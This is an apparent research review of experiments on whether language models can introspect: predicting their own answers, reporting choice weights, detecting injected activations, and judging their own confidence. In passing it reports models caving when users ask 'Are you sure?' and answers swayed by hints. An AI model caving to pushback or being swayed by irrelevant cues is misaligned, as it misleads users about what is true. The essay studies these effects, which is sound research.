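In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can predict their own answers. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its answer would be if it had to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". The model couldn't write out the answer or any reasoning first. They then compared its prediction with what it wrote when given the phrase in a separate conversation. If it wrote "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". Before training on this task, models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, its accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

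The researchers trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behavior to test whether the records alone could explain this.

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain its advantage. More data wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But the older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

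The training examples gave only the most likely answer to each prompt, but the trained models could also predict how often they would give other answers. Suppose a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. On a task like this, training Llama on its own behavior cut the average difference between its predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7. Training it on another model's behavior left the difference at 21.3.

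Binder and colleagues also took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training changed how the model answered but included no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, it predicted its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a fixed set of memorized facts about itself, it would have predicted the old behavior more often than the new.

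The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves by computing the answer they would give ("Fuji") while processing the question, then extracting the requested feature ("u"). This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, since a model can't compute a whole film review before it writes the first word. They did no better than guessing the most common reply when asked to predict the sentiment of a review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of their response.

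The self-trained models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own reaction with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's records, predicted it with 76.5%. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their situation, the training helped with one task that closely resembled the training itself, but not consistently with the others.

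Predicting an answer also differs from knowing whether it is right. A model could correctly predict that it will answer "1871" without knowing whether the treaty dates from that year. Self-simulation could still help the model judge its knowledge if it showed how much the model's possible answers vary. The model could then report low confidence when no answer stands out, although that confidence would measure consistency rather than accuracy.

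### Reporting the reasons for a choice

Self-simulation can reveal what a model will choose but not why. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report the factors that determine their choices. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Each option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. The character preferred the option with the higher total

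$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the normalized value of an attribute and $w_i$ its weight. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices for each character but never showed them the weights.

The models learned to choose accordingly. When the researchers then asked how heavily the models were weighing each attribute, the models' reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Guesses from copies without this training barely correlated with the same weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what buyers want can't explain the reports. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because they reported the weights in separate conversations.

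The researchers then trained the models to introspect by showing them the correct weights for half the characters, and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest found in people (about 0.80). Training on all 100 characters also improved the models' reports about new characters, whose preferences the researchers had not instilled. These correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini.

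This last result is the best evidence that the skill transfers, but the random weights no longer rule out guessing. When a model chooses for a new character, its choices depend on its assumptions about what that character would want, and another model might make similar assumptions. Training a second model on the same reports would show how much of the improvement it could match without access to the first model's states.

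Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. Training a model to prefer high ceilings may also teach it to describe itself as preferring them, so it could report the preference without examining how it chooses. They also distinguish these reports from confidence judgments, because a model can accurately describe how it reached an answer yet misjudge whether the answer is true.

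### Reading altered activations

Researchers can check a report about an internal state more directly if they set the state themselves. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude models sometimes noticed when he added a pattern representing a concept to their activations. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that asking small models whether they noticed such a change isn't a reliable test. The added pattern made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

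They therefore showed models ten sentences, added the pattern to the activations for only one of them, and asked which sentence it was. Guessing gives 10%. Fine-tuning on this task raised accuracy, averaged over different layers and strengths of the pattern:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

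The paper also reports transfer to a second task, choosing which of two sentences received the stronger pattern. One version of the training raised the smallest model's average accuracy on this task from 30.2% to 52.2%, only about the 50% expected from guessing. At the best combination of layer and strength, its accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so some transfer probably occurred. The two larger models still averaged below 50% with the training that had worked best on the first task.

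An injected pattern also differs from anything a model normally has to monitor. Hahami and colleagues leave open whether the trained models would notice an internal conflict that arose naturally. A model might find the altered sentence only because the activations there look unusual, and that ability would not help it judge ordinary activations.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show the opposite failure in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained small models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active a particular neuron was when the model read a particular word. Ordinary training produced accurate reports on new text. But when the researchers changed the neuron's activity without changing the text, most reports didn't change to match. The models had learned to infer the neuron's usual activity from the text instead of reading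 it from the neuron. This is causal bypass, in which a report is accurate but doesn't depend on the state it describes.

To correct this, Tang and colleagues also set the neuron to random values during training and taught the model to report those values. In simplified form, the training minimizes

$$w\,L_{\text{natural}}+(1-w)\,L_{\text{altered}},$$

where the two terms are the errors in reporting natural and altered values, and $w$ sets their relative importance. (A further term keeps the model's ordinary behavior from drifting.) Reports of altered values became much more accurate, and reports of natural values remained accurate. The advantage over ordinary training was largest on text where ordinary training had done worst, such as Bengali. This is what one would expect if a report that depends on the neuron survives a change of subject better than a guess based on the text.

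The training seems to have created this access instead of uncovering an existing ability. When the researchers let training change only how the model answered the question, and not how it processed the earlier text, its reports of altered values were no better than chance. The new ability carried over to other positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers left out of the training.

### Reports that keep up with the model

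A model may change as it learns to report on itself, so that its training examples describe an earlier version of it. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, ICML, 2026; not the Guo cited earlier on rewarding stated confidence) studied how this affects the reports. Qwen3 8B was given exam questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and trained to say whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. The correct replies were based on how the model behaved before training.

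By the end of training, the model's behavior had shifted on some questions. When its old and new behavior called for different reports, its reports matched the new behavior 79% of the time, even though all its training examples described the old behavior. The match rate was 82% for moral judgments that might depend on whether the user was telling their own story, and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role.

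This happened only when the researchers also trained the model to stay close to its original behavior. Without that constraint, its behavior drifted further and its reports matched the old behavior better. In another experiment, they varied how often the training examples agreed with the model's current behavior. With at least 70% agreement, the reports described the current model well. At 60% or less, they described neither the current model nor the original.

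Reports and behavior also seemed to depend on the same computation. When Guo and colleagues transferred activations between questions, changes that affected the answer had a similar effect on the report about it, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the constraint on behavior. They also taught the model answers to nonsense questions without training it on reports about them. The model then correctly described the effect of a hint for 90.5% of those questions and 79.8% of new ones.

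These results are encouraging, but a model can report on a hint by reusing the computation that produces its answer. To report whether the answer is correct, it has to compare the answer with the truth, which it can do only through its other knowledge. Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, so it is unclear whether learning to report one kind would help a model report another.

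### When outsiders do equally well

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on a much wider range of behavior. They built a program that looks for unexpected behavior in realistic conversations, edits the prompt and records whether the behavior changes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies because the parameter names, "max" and "min", misled it about what the code did. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 replies.

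They then trained Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B to say whether a given edit would change their own behavior. Both improved on cases outside the training data, including conversations from a different source and questions with hints. This is wider transfer than earlier training of this kind had shown. But the trained models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a separate model that read the same conversations.

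For a stricter test, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on records of their own behavior and on records of each other's. Each model did as well when trained on the other's records as when trained on its own. The researchers found no evidence of privileged access, and the training had apparently taught both models how prompts affect language models in general.

The contrast with *Looking Inward* probably comes from the tasks. Two models may complete the same phrase with different words, so one has little basis for guessing the second letter of the other's completion. The effect of a misleading name or a strict instruction is easier to work out from the conversation, and it may be similar in both models. If so, a small private signal could go unnoticed, as in the comparisons of correctness, where models mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions.

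### Two conditions for introspection

Some researchers wouldn't accept even a clear advantage over outsiders as evidence of introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. The second is that the model must form a representation about those states, such as "I produced this answer by guessing", and base its report on that representation.

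The second condition is needed because everything a language model does depends on its internal states. A model that labels a review as positive uses its activations, but it describes the review, not itself. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large, and it would often be right without representing anything about the model. Self-simulation meets the first condition but not the second, because the model computes an answer and extracts a feature of it without representing how it computed the answer.

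Singh and colleagues then re-examined two kinds of experiment that others had interpreted as introspection. In the first, a model sees sentences with labels calculated from its own activations and has to label new sentences. Llama 3.1 8B could do this, but so could a simple classifier that received only the words' numerical codes, before any layer of the model had processed them. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, while still calculating them from the activations, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

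A related experiment asked models how strongly they held a stored fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, against a false claim in the prompt. The correct reply was one of three levels calculated from the model's activations. Here the classifier saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and none of the rest of the prompt:

| | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Stored fact: model's report | 0.46 | 0.48 |
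| Stored fact: classifier | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| False claim: model's report | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| False claim: classifier | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The classifier was at least as accurate in every case, perhaps because a place's name reveals how often the training text mentioned it. As with familiarity, a report that seems to describe how strongly the model has stored a fact can come from a property of the words in the question.

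The other kind of experiment, Lindsey's test with altered activations, compared altered trials only with ordinary ones, so a model could pass by noticing anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which could detect altered activations to some extent, often mistook these odd prompts for alterations. Adding "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible reply didn't solve the problem. When Llama's activations were altered in one version of the test, it correctly said so 40% of the time and said the prompt was manipulated 38% of the time.

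These controls show that the earlier results don't establish introspection, but they don't show that models are incapable of it. Singh and colleagues tested models without introspection training because training might install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. They expect models could learn to tell an altered activation from an odd prompt. Another group had already trained a 32-billion-parameter model to detect 95.5% of alterations with no false alarms.

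Their second condition is also stricter than good monitoring requires. A model that lowered its confidence when several answers competed would be useful even if it didn't represent itself as uncertain. Privileged access would help a user decide which answers to check if it made the model's confidence more accurate. A representation of the model's own states would matter to that user only if it improved accuracy further.

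### Does it help a model judge what it knows?

No study seems to have shown that introspection training makes a model better at judging whether it knows the answer to questions outside the training. The studies above trained models to report letters, preferences, altered sentences, neurons and the effects of prompts. Binder and colleagues found no consistent gains on other tests of self-knowledge, which is a reason to doubt that these skills carry over to confidence in factual answers, although those tests covered much more than confidence.

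Training on confidence itself sometimes carries over to new subjects. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained only on mathematics also became better calibrated on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts. The model got very few of these questions right, so it could have been well calibrated just by giving every answer low confidence. But it was also competitive with leading 2025 models at telling right answers from wrong ones.

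*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) found a limit to such transfer. Training on whether answers were right outperformed other methods on trivia, but not when the researchers tested the same models on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

Experiments by Yax and colleagues suggest an explanation. Their models' ability to track consistency carried over to new subjects better than their ability to track accuracy. The models also learned to predict consistency early in training and accuracy only later. On new medical topics with four options, Qwen3.5 9B never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, although it consistently chose the same wrong option on many questions. On new arithmetic topics, its predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.99, but those topics were similar to the ones it had trained on.

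By itself, transfer to new subjects is therefore weak evidence of introspection. Binder and colleagues argue that it supports introspection because links between a question's features and a model's success are unlikely to hold across very different subjects. But some probably do, such as the tendency of rare names and exact dates to cause errors. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) raises the further difficulty that judging correctness mixes knowledge of oneself with knowledge of the subject. A model that knows Canberra is the capital of Australia can reject "Sydney" without any insight into its own memory.

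### The missing control

Suppose researchers train model A to predict features of its own answers other than whether they are right, and its confidence then becomes better at separating right answers from wrong ones on new subjects. Practice with questions about itself might have caused the improvement, regardless of what the examples contained. To check, the researchers could train a copy of A on the same questions with the correct replies shuffled. Records from another model would be a poor substitute, because Guo and colleagues found that Qwen learned to describe its own behavior even from Llama's records, which agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time.

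Model A might also have become better at recognizing questions that are hard for any model, so the researchers would again have to compare it with an outsider, especially on questions that only one of the two models gets right.

These controls still wouldn't show that A's confidence depends on what it has stored. To test that, researchers have to change A's knowledge while keeping the questions the same, much as Tang and colleagues changed a neuron while keeping the text the same. They could invent 200 people, train A on equally long biographies of them, and include a birthplace in only half. The names would then be equally familiar. Confidence based on familiarity would be about the same for all 200 birthplaces, while confidence based on stored knowledge would be higher for the 100 that A had read. In the second case, A's confidence should also rise for the other 100 once it learned them,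 without any new training on confidence.

The birthplaces that A had read but couldn't recall would be the most revealing cases. An outsider with a list of everything A had read would expect A to recall them, so only a judgment that drew on A's own memory should assign them low confidence.
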